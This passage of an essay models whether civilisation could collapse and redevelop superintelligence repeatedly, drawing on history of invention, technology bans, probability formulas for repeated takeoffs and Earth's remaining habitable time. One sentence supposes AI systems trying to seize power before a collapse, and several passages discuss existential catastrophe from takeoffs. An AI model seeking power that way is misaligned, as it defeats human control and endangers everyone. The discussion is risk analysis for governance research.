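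He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might never develop a technology that was within their reach, even though they continued to do research in general. A first takeoff would show that superintelligence can be built, leaving only the second possibility. A lasting ban on AI in a society that continued the rest of its science would be an example. The conjecture would not apply to a society too poor to do any research. It also sets no date, so a delay of 10,000 years would be compatible with it.

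Inventors often come up with the same thing at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Computers are a later example. Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, British codebreakers had an electronic machine running by early 1944, and the US Army paid for another to calculate artillery tables. Zuse knew little of the Allied work, but all the designers had learned the same mathematics and could use the same telephone relays and radio valves. Simultaneous inventions therefore suggest that a new device tends to appear soon after its parts do. They are weaker evidence that the parts themselves would appear in a society that had developed differently.

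Computing also pays at every stage of its development. Even a machine that only breaks codes or keeps a bank's accounts is worth having, and the profits help pay for a better one. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, observes that people have found it easier to give up technologies that take a long time to develop and earn nothing along the way. AI would be harder to give up because the computers that lead to it make money, and because rival states would have military reasons to pursue it.

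A small or poor society might still stall before it developed AI. The neural network that set off the current AI boom in 2012 ran on graphics chips designed for video games, and buyers of phones and computers have since helped pay for chip factories that can cost $20 billion each. Without a market of that size, a rebuilt society might have only 1970s-level computers for a very long time.

### Why industry began in Britain

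Bostrom's conjecture allows for a good deal of luck. He notes that someone could give technology a central role in history and still think that, if history ran again, invention would be slow and steady, with no Industrial Revolution.

Skilled societies have often gone without inventions that look obvious afterwards. According to Verfassungsblog, people had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the wheel in Mesoamerica as another example. But archaeologists have found small wheeled figures there, so people evidently knew the principle. They had little use for carts without draught animals. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze device that predicted eclipses, by about the first century BC, and no known machine matched its complexity for more than a thousand years.

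Economic historians disagree about why industry began in Britain. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines there earlier than elsewhere. He calculated that a spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, returned about 38% a year on its cost in England but only 2.5% in France, and lost money in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since found that English spinners earned much less than Allen assumed, which weakens this example.

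Joel Mokyr puts more weight on a culture in which scientists, craftsmen and manufacturers exchanged useful knowledge and expected it to improve life. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. He thinks Britain pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and could import cotton and food grown in the Americas.

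These explanations imply different prospects for survivors. If Allen is right, a rebuilt society would mechanise where labour was expensive and energy cheap. Labour might well be scarce after a collapse, as it was in Europe after the Black Death, but energy would probably be expensive too. The same prices would later affect AI, because it replaces workers with machines that need a lot of electricity. If Mokyr is right, much would depend on whether the habit of sharing and testing knowledge survived. If Pomeranz is right, survivors would have plenty of land in a nearly empty world but less coal within easy reach.

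However, only one region would have to succeed. Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that smugglers frequently got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and that the government gave up the bans as futile by the 1840s. If one part of a rebuilt world developed AI, the others could probably copy it.

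### Technologies that people have restricted or given up

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more investigation. The Verfassungsblog article's examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered. It argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they easily forget weapons that were never built.

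It is often unclear whether people gave up a technology because it was dangerous or because it didn't work well enough. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were expensive as well as risky. Restraint by most countries would also not be enough to prevent another takeoff, since one country might be enough to cause it. Most states that considered nuclear weapons decided against them, but nine have them today.

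Japan's abandonment of guns, the best-known case of a society giving up a technology, is largely a myth. In his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, Noel Perrin claimed that Japan stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637, and Maas's article still lists a 250-year ban on firearms. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains why historians of Japan reject this account. In 1687, villagers in one domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, officials in another domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and a new lord returned them the next year. Villagers mainly used guns to hunt and protect crops from animals. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes how guns became everyday tools for some owners and ceremonial objects for others.

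The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, controlled gunmaking and required licences. In peacetime, gunsmiths also sold fewer guns and had little reason to improve them. Flintlocks reached Japan by 1643 but never came into general use. This restraint lasted because the shoguns faced no serious rival at home or abroad for most of that time. It broke down after American warships arrived in 1853, when Japanese domains hurried to buy modern weapons. A rebuilt world of competing states would be more like Japan in the 1540s, when warlords were fighting one another and local smiths copied Portuguese guns within about two years of first seeing them.

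Modern restraint on human cloning has been more complete. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of babies. Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person may well be possible, but nobody has produced credible evidence of having done it. This restraint is only about thirty years old, though, and governments give up very little by it, because cloned babies would give a country no advantage over its rivals.

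One person can easily break a norm against using a technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against it. China imprisoned him, but the twins had already been born. Punishing the first group to break a ban on AI could likewise come too late.

### What people would remember

Knowing about the first superintelligence could deter people from building another or encourage them to, depending on what they thought had caused the collapse. If AI systems had tried to seize power, survivors might teach their children to fear AI. But if a pandemic had ended a period in which AI cured diseases and made people rich, the survivors' descendants might see that period as a golden age and want it back.

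Nuclear weapons show that a terrible example can both deter people and attract them. Nobody has used one in war since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but the bombings also proved that the weapon worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the years just after the war as a rare period in which the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. One lesson researchers draw for AI is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

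Fear can fade within a lifetime. Václav Fanta and colleagues studied where people founded villages near the Vltava river, in what is now the Czech Republic, over several centuries. After a major flood, people built on higher ground, but only for about a generation, while witnesses were still alive. Books could preserve the facts of an AI disaster for much longer, though readers might not feel the same urgency as witnesses.

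Religious prohibitions can last even longer. Many Jews have avoided pork for more than two thousand years, but they give up little by doing so, and the practice does not depend on anyone else doing the same. The medieval Church's ban on lending at interest is a closer parallel to a ban on AI, because lending was profitable. Merchants disguised the interest as currency-exchange charges, and Christian governments gradually legalized charging interest.

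### How long a ban would have to last

A ban would end the cycle only if it lasted as long as people could build AI. A ban that failed after 500 years would only delay the next round by 500 years.

According to Bostrom, a permanent refusal would require enough people to turn against further development, and it would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years or more. He adds that the means of enforcement, such as a global surveillance system, could themselves transform society.

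Even a small yearly risk adds up over such periods. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody breaks the ban and succeeds in building advanced AI. The chance that the ban is still intact after t years is then

0.999ᵗ

At a constant yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting a century is about 90%, falling to 37% for 1,000 years and 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

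The 0.1% annual risk is for the whole world, so it would be harder to achieve if more states could build AI. If 20 states could, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the ban in a given year, the total risk would be about 2% a year, and the ban would have only an even chance of lasting 35 years. To bring the total back down to 0.1%, each state could break the ban no more than once in 20,000 years on average. In reality, the states would influence one another. A powerful alliance might deter cheating, but a rumour that one country was cheating might persuade others to start.

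The yearly risk would probably also change over time. A ban that had stood for centuries might come to seem natural, which would lower the risk, but technical progress would make the ban easier to break. Barnett (2026, *The Closing Window*) considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Training a leading model may now take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. But he cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that needed 100,000 chips would need only one after about ten and a half years.

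Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably have to restrict AI research as well to hold back progress for more than a few months. They could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He notes that few people can currently advance the most capable AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. States would also have to convince their rivals that they had no hidden chips or secret programmes, which could mean letting foreign inspectors into military sites.

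A rebuilt society could start from a better position by adopting a ban before anyone had made an advanced chip. It would have no stockpiles to find, and Barnett considers new chip production much easier to track than chips already sold. But the ban would also have to hold back electronics made for other purposes, so the society might have to give up many of computing's medical, commercial and military uses.

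A ban is therefore more likely to delay a second takeoff by decades or centuries than to prevent it for good. The main exception would be a world government stable enough to enforce the ban indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could make this kind of stability possible, but a government that banned AI would have to rely on human officials, and no human government has lasted anywhere near 10,000 years.

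## How many takeoffs to expect

Multiplying the chances at each step of the cycle gives an expected number of takeoffs. Most of these chances are guesses, so the results mainly show which assumptions matter.

### MacAskill's model of repeated runs

MacAskill's basic formula for Sisyphus risk allows for at most one setback, but in an appendix he lets setbacks repeat. Each run through the dangerous period ends in existential catastrophe with probability p. If civilisation avoids that, it suffers a catastrophic setback with probability q and has to start again. Otherwise it reaches lasting security. One run therefore leads to another with probability (1 − p)q.

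Let N be the expected number of runs. There is always a first run, and with probability (1 − p)q civilisation ends up back where it started, with N more runs to expect. So

N = 1 + (1 − p)q × N, which gives N = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The same reasoning gives E, the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in the end:

E = p + (1 − p)q × E, which gives E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If p and q are both 10%, N is 1.099 and E is 10.99%, so the possibility of setbacks raises each by about a tenth. The formula with a single setback gave 10.9% for E, so third and later runs add less than a tenth of a percentage point. If q is 50% and p is still 10%, N is about 1.8 and E about 18%. As q approaches 100%, so does E, even if p is small, because civilisation keeps facing the same danger until it doesn't survive.

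Preventing setbacks is still usually less valuable than making each run safer, because p applies to every run and q matters only by creating extra ones. If both risks start at 10%, lowering p by one percentage point lowers E by about 1.1 points, while lowering q by one point lowers E by only about 0.11. A small cut in q lowers E more than an equal cut in p only when p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. That requires q to be above 91% if p is 10%, or above 75% if p is 50%.

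One reader of MacAskill's draft suggested that comparing proportional cuts might be more natural, since some work reduces a risk by a fraction of its size. Cutting q by a small fraction helps more than cutting p by the same fraction when q is above 1/(2 − p), or about 53% if p is 10%. This threshold is much lower, but setbacks must still be more likely than not.

### From runs to takeoffs

MacAskill's formula assumes that civilisation always recovers from a setback and always develops advanced AI again. To count takeoffs, we need a probability for each of these steps. Let s be the chance that survivors rebuild an industrial society, and a the chance that this society has a takeoff of its own. We also need to read q more narrowly, as the chance of a reset rather than of any catastrophic setback. Once one takeoff has happened, the chance of another is

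r = (1 − p) × q × s × a

If these probabilities stay the same, the chance of a third takeoff is r², the chance of a fourth is r³, and the expected number of takeoffs, including the first, is 1/(1 − r). The table uses p = 10%, s = 95% and a = 90%. The value of s is close to MacAskill's estimate for recovery, while the values of p and a are only illustrations.

| Chance of a reset (q) | Chance of a second takeoff | Chance of a third takeoff | Expected number of takeoffs |
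|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 38% | 15% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 77% | 59% | 4.3 |

The last row is the extreme case, in which no civilisation ever makes itself secure. Even then, the expected number of takeoffs is only 4.3, because the series can also end at any of the other three steps. There is a 43% chance that it ends in an existential catastrophe after a takeoff, a 20% chance that survivors never rebuild, and a 37% chance that it ends with an industrial society that never has another takeoff. MacAskill's formula, which leaves out the last two endings, would give ten runs. The number of takeoffs also varies a lot around the average. With q at 100%, there is a 23% chance that the first takeoff is the only one and a 9% chance of at least ten.

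A safer world can have more takeoffs. When q is 50%, reducing p from 10% to zero raises the chance of a second takeoff from 38% to 43%, because more civilisations survive superintelligence and later collapse for some other reason.

### When the probabilities change

The second run could be more or less dangerous than the first. MacAskill suggests that it could be more dangerous if survivors had worse governments and fewer resources, or inherited dangerous technologies without the habits needed to handle them safely. It could be less dangerous if they took the first collapse as a warning and built more cautious institutions. He expects later societies to do worse than today's, which he thinks is on course to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If the existential risk is 5% in the first run and 20% in the second, and the chance of a setback between them is 10%, the Sisyphus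 risk is about 2%, or two-fifths of the risk in the first run.

The risk from a rerun also depends on what the probabilities mean. Another of MacAskill's readers illustrated this with two coins. A fair coin that lands heads once may land tails next time, but if a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which, the first toss shows how every later toss will land. Alignment could be like the second coin. Suppose p is 10% because there is a 10% chance that alignment is too hard for any civilisation. A civilisation that survived its first superintelligence would then know that alignment was possible, and a rerun would add no further risk.

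The same distinction matters even more for q. Suppose q is 50% because there is an even chance that all civilisations with superintelligence eventually suffer a reset and an even chance that none do, rather than because each civilisation has an even chance of one. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of a second takeoff is still 38%, but the chance of a third doubles from 15% to 30%, and the expected number of takeoffs rises from 1.6 to 2.7. A single reset would then show that any later civilisation with superintelligence would eventually suffer one too. A low average estimate of q is therefore compatible with a long series of takeoffs, if it includes some chance that superintelligent civilisations are always fragile.

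### Following a civilisation through each stage

Arepo's *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the cycle into more stages. It uses Markov chains, in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. In the simplest version, people can be struggling to survive, preindustrial, industrial, in a "time of perils" when they have the weapons to wreck their own civilisation, or settled on more than one planet. There are also two states that the system can't leave. One is extinction and the other is settlement around more than one star, which Arepo treats as permanent safety.

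*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) drops the struggle for survival from the earlier model, because Rodriguez's work suggested that people would almost certainly get through it. It also separates the present time of perils from later ones. A later civilisation would have to survive its own equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis and would have little or no fossil fuel, but it could learn from at least one earlier catastrophe.

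A more detailed model includes the number of past collapses, so that the chances of recovering and of reaching safety can change each time. If each civilisation uses up resources that the next one needs, humanity may have only a few attempts, however long the Earth remains habitable. In the table's extreme case, where q is 100%, the expected number of takeoffs falls from 4.3 to 2.6 if each recovery is only 80% as likely as the one before. Arepo points out that under these conditions, leaving resources for later civilisations might do more good than helping the next one recover quickly. A nuclear war might also be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people, because it would destroy materials that several later civilisations could have used.

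If the chances hardly fell from one attempt to the next, humanity might have hundreds of attempts. Small but lasting harms, such as accumulated diseases or leftover warming, would then matter more because they would affect every attempt.

The most detailed model also includes setbacks too small to cause a collapse. In Arepo's example, a civilisation in its time of perils has a 0.2% chance of collapse each year. An economic depression that delays progress by ten years adds ten years of that risk, which lowers the civilisation's chance of getting through without a collapse by about 2%.

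Arepo later put rough guesses into a working version of the model. On his pessimistic guesses, the chance of eventually settling other star systems is 38% today and would be 22% after a collapse to preindustrial technology. On his optimistic guesses, it would fall from 70% to 59%. David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global catastrophes, gave guesses that would take it from 62% to 45%. In all three versions, a collapse would be a serious loss but far from a final one. The guesses differ more on today's chance than on how much a collapse would reduce it.

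These models don't give a number of takeoffs, because none of their states represents superintelligence, and Arepo acknowledges that their treatment of AI is crude. They also leave out how long a dark age lasts. After 10,000 years, forests would have regrown and much of the extra carbon dioxide would have left the air, so a society might find it easier to industrialise than it would after 500 years.

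Arepo also considers a civilisation that has reached its hundredth attempt without going extinct or settling among the stars. Its members should conclude that both outcomes are very unlikely in any one attempt. He came to think that people today shouldn't try to account for such future discoveries in their estimates. That may be sensible for someone deciding what to do now, but a forecast of the number of takeoffs has to allow for them. In the example with q at 50%, allowing for them doubled the chance of a third takeoff.

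### Whether the cycle could continue forever

As Bostrom points out, an endless cycle would need a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. An accident that affected only some of them wouldn't be enough, because eventually one would escape it. He calls the required cause a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", like a thermostat that stops civilisation from rising too high or falling too low.

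The formula for takeoffs supports him. If r stays constant below 100%, the series is certain to end. It could continue forever only if r were exactly 100% or approached 100% quickly enough. For example, if the chance of the series ending were 1/4 after the first takeoff, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third and so on, it would have a 50% chance of never ending. But for r to rise like this, civilisations would have to become ever more reliable at surviving, rebuilding and developing superintelligence without learning to prevent a reset.

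Some causes of collapse limit themselves. A disease spreads less easily once the survivors are few and scattered, and people without industry can't build more nuclear warheads. This helps explain why some people might survive each time, but not why every advanced civilisation would fall. Wong and Bartlett's hypothesis comes closer to a thermostat, since the crises they describe would presumably ease once a civilisation had shrunk. But under their hypothesis, a civilisation could also escape by giving up rapid growth.

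An endless cycle is even less plausible if every civilisation builds a superintelligence, because that system might prevent the next collapse or end the cycle by killing everyone. In Vinge's Wheel of Time, no civilisation ever builds one, so each is about as vulnerable as the last.

A few repetitions are still possible. They wouldn't need a calibrated mechanism or even a common cause, since a pandemic could end one civilisation and a war the next. If r were 50%, there would be a 25% chance of at least three takeoffs but only about a 0.1% chance of at least eleven.

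### How much time there is

The longer each cycle of collapse and recovery takes, the fewer can fit into the Earth's future. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes simulations of these cycles over 1,000 years. The two most cyclical scenarios averaged about 10 and 7.5 collapses, while another averaged about two. Collapses were most frequent when civilisations used up resources quickly and regained only a small part of them after each collapse, because the smaller stock soon ran out. When depletion was slow and recovery was strong, there were no collapses.

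Ten collapses in 1,000 years is one per century, which leaves very little time to lose the chip industry, forget how it worked and rebuild it, so most collapses that frequent would probably be milder than a reset. Rodriguez roughly estimates that recovery from a severe collapse would take 100 to 33,000 years, and the rebuilt civilisation might last some time before it fell. A cycle of 10,000 years is a reasonable round figure for illustration.

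The Earth should remain habitable for far longer than that. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in a warmer climate rain dissolves rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Either the heat or the lack of carbon dioxide will eventually kill land plants. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model to estimate when. If rock weathering responds strongly to temperature, in 1.35 billion years carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the usual limit for the plants that cope best with low levels. Haqq-Misra and Wolf suggest that some plants could survive at 1 part per million, which would extend the limit to 1.84 billion years. If weathering responds only weakly, carbon dioxide stays level and heat kills the plants instead. Most land plants would die in about 1.68 billion years, when the average temperature passes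 50 °C, and the rest in 1.87 billion.

Earlier estimates were much shorter. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield gave the photosynthetic biosphere only 100 million years, and a widely used calculation from 1992 gave it 900 million. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tested whether reactions in the seabed could shorten the biosphere's lifespan, and found it very likely that complex life on land would last more than about a billion years. For irregular volcanic activity, it found only that the chance of a lifespan below a billion years is under 50%.

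People might run out of oxygen before plants die out. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) estimates that oxygen will fall below a tenth of its present level in about 1.05 billion years, give or take 160 million. People need more than half of today's level, so they would run short sooner. However, the estimate relied on a simpler kind of climate model, which Haqq-Misra and Wolf found tends to exaggerate future warming, so the real limit may be later.

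A billion years would allow 100,000 cycles of 10,000 years each, so lack of time is very unlikely to end the series. In the table's most extreme case, the first and last takeoffs would be only about 33,000 years apart on average. The series would have even a 50% chance of lasting the whole billion years only if its chance of ending in any one cycle were about 1 in 140,000 or lower.

Our own species might not last that long. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 870,000, the upper limit Rodriguez uses, humanity would have an even chance of surviving about 600,000 years, which would still be enough for 60 cycles.

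### A restart by another species

If humans died out, the rest of the Earth's habitable time would be available to another species. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Arepo's work, estimated how likely it was to produce a new civilisation. He began with the 66 million years between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the present, then doubled the figure to allow for further mass extinctions. If the average wait is 132 million years and the Earth stays habitable for another billion, the chance that no intelligent species evolves is

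e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%

Arepo replied that the Earth might suit intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. With 100 million years, the chance of failure would be 47%.

A more serious weakness is that Grilo based the average wait on one case, which had to be a success because otherwise nobody would be here to measure it. If another species had to pass even one step that takes 50 billion years on average, its chance of doing so in a billion years would be 2%. Earth's history is compatible with both a 2% chance and a 99.95% chance.

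Success looks somewhat more likely if the Earth stays habitable for longer than earlier estimates suggested. In the hard-steps model, the more steps there are, the closer to the end of the habitable period intelligent life tends to appear. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) assumes that intelligent life has had about 4.4 billion years to evolve and that 0.9 billion remain, which implies roughly five hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that plants may last up to another 1.86 billion years, so there may have been fewer hard steps than researchers thought. The same simple calculation would then give two or three.

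A new intelligent species would still have to develop industry and AI, and it would inherit almost nothing from us. Even the best glass archives have a tested lifetime of tens of thousands of years at most, and they would need to last tens of millions. If the new species did have a takeoff, it would be the Earth's second, but not a repeat by human survivors.

### Whether it has happened before

If another species could build a civilisation after us, one might also have done so before us. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether geologists would be able to detect an earlier industrial civilisation, meaning one that could harness external energy sources on a global scale.

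Direct evidence would probably be lost after about four million years. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and very little old land surface survives. The oldest large area still exposed, in the Negev desert, is about 1.8 million years old. The ocean floor is continually recycled, so its sediments go back only about 170 million years. Fossils might not help either, because a species that had existed for as short a time as ours might have left none. Only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons are known from the entire time dinosaurs existed.

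A civilisation would also leave chemical traces, but these could be hard to recognise. Schmidt and Frank expect ours to appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimetres thick. Burning fossil fuels changes the balance of carbon isotopes, fertiliser changes the balance of nitrogen isotopes, and mining and industry add unusual amounts of metal. But natural events have left similar traces. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the Earth by 5–7 °C, and sediments from that time show many of the changes geologists would expect from an industrial age. Volcanic activity is a likely explanation. The release seems to have been slower than today's, but dating is too imprecise to distinguish a change over a few centuries from one over a few thousand years.

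Some traces would be more distinctive. Plastics and other synthetic chemicals might survive in sediment, although nobody knows for how long. A large nuclear war could leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years and no known natural source except supernovae. About 62% would remain after 56 million years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible evidence for alien technology, suggests looking for plastics and for strange rock structures left by large mines. But another civilisation might never have made plastics or fought a nuclear war, and one that relied on solar or hydroelectric power would have left much fainter traces. A long-lived civilisation might be no easier to find than a brief one, because it would probably have had to damage its surroundings less to last.

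Schmidt and Frank also suggest that one industrial civilisation's carbon emissions could help create fuel for a later one. Past releases of carbon often left parts of the ocean without oxygen, so dead plants and animals sank and were buried instead of decaying. Over millions of years, some of this material became oil and gas. This process would take far too long to help human survivors of a collapse, but it could help another species.

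They strongly doubt that any earlier industrial civilisation existed, and warn against using one to explain every unusual layer of rock. There is even less reason to suspect an earlier takeoff, because a superintelligence that lasted would probably have changed the planet far more visibly than a brief industrial age. Any earlier takeoff would have to have been undone and its traces buried. We can be much more confident about our own species, because physical evidence survives from its whole existence and archaeologists have found no sign of an earlier industrial age.
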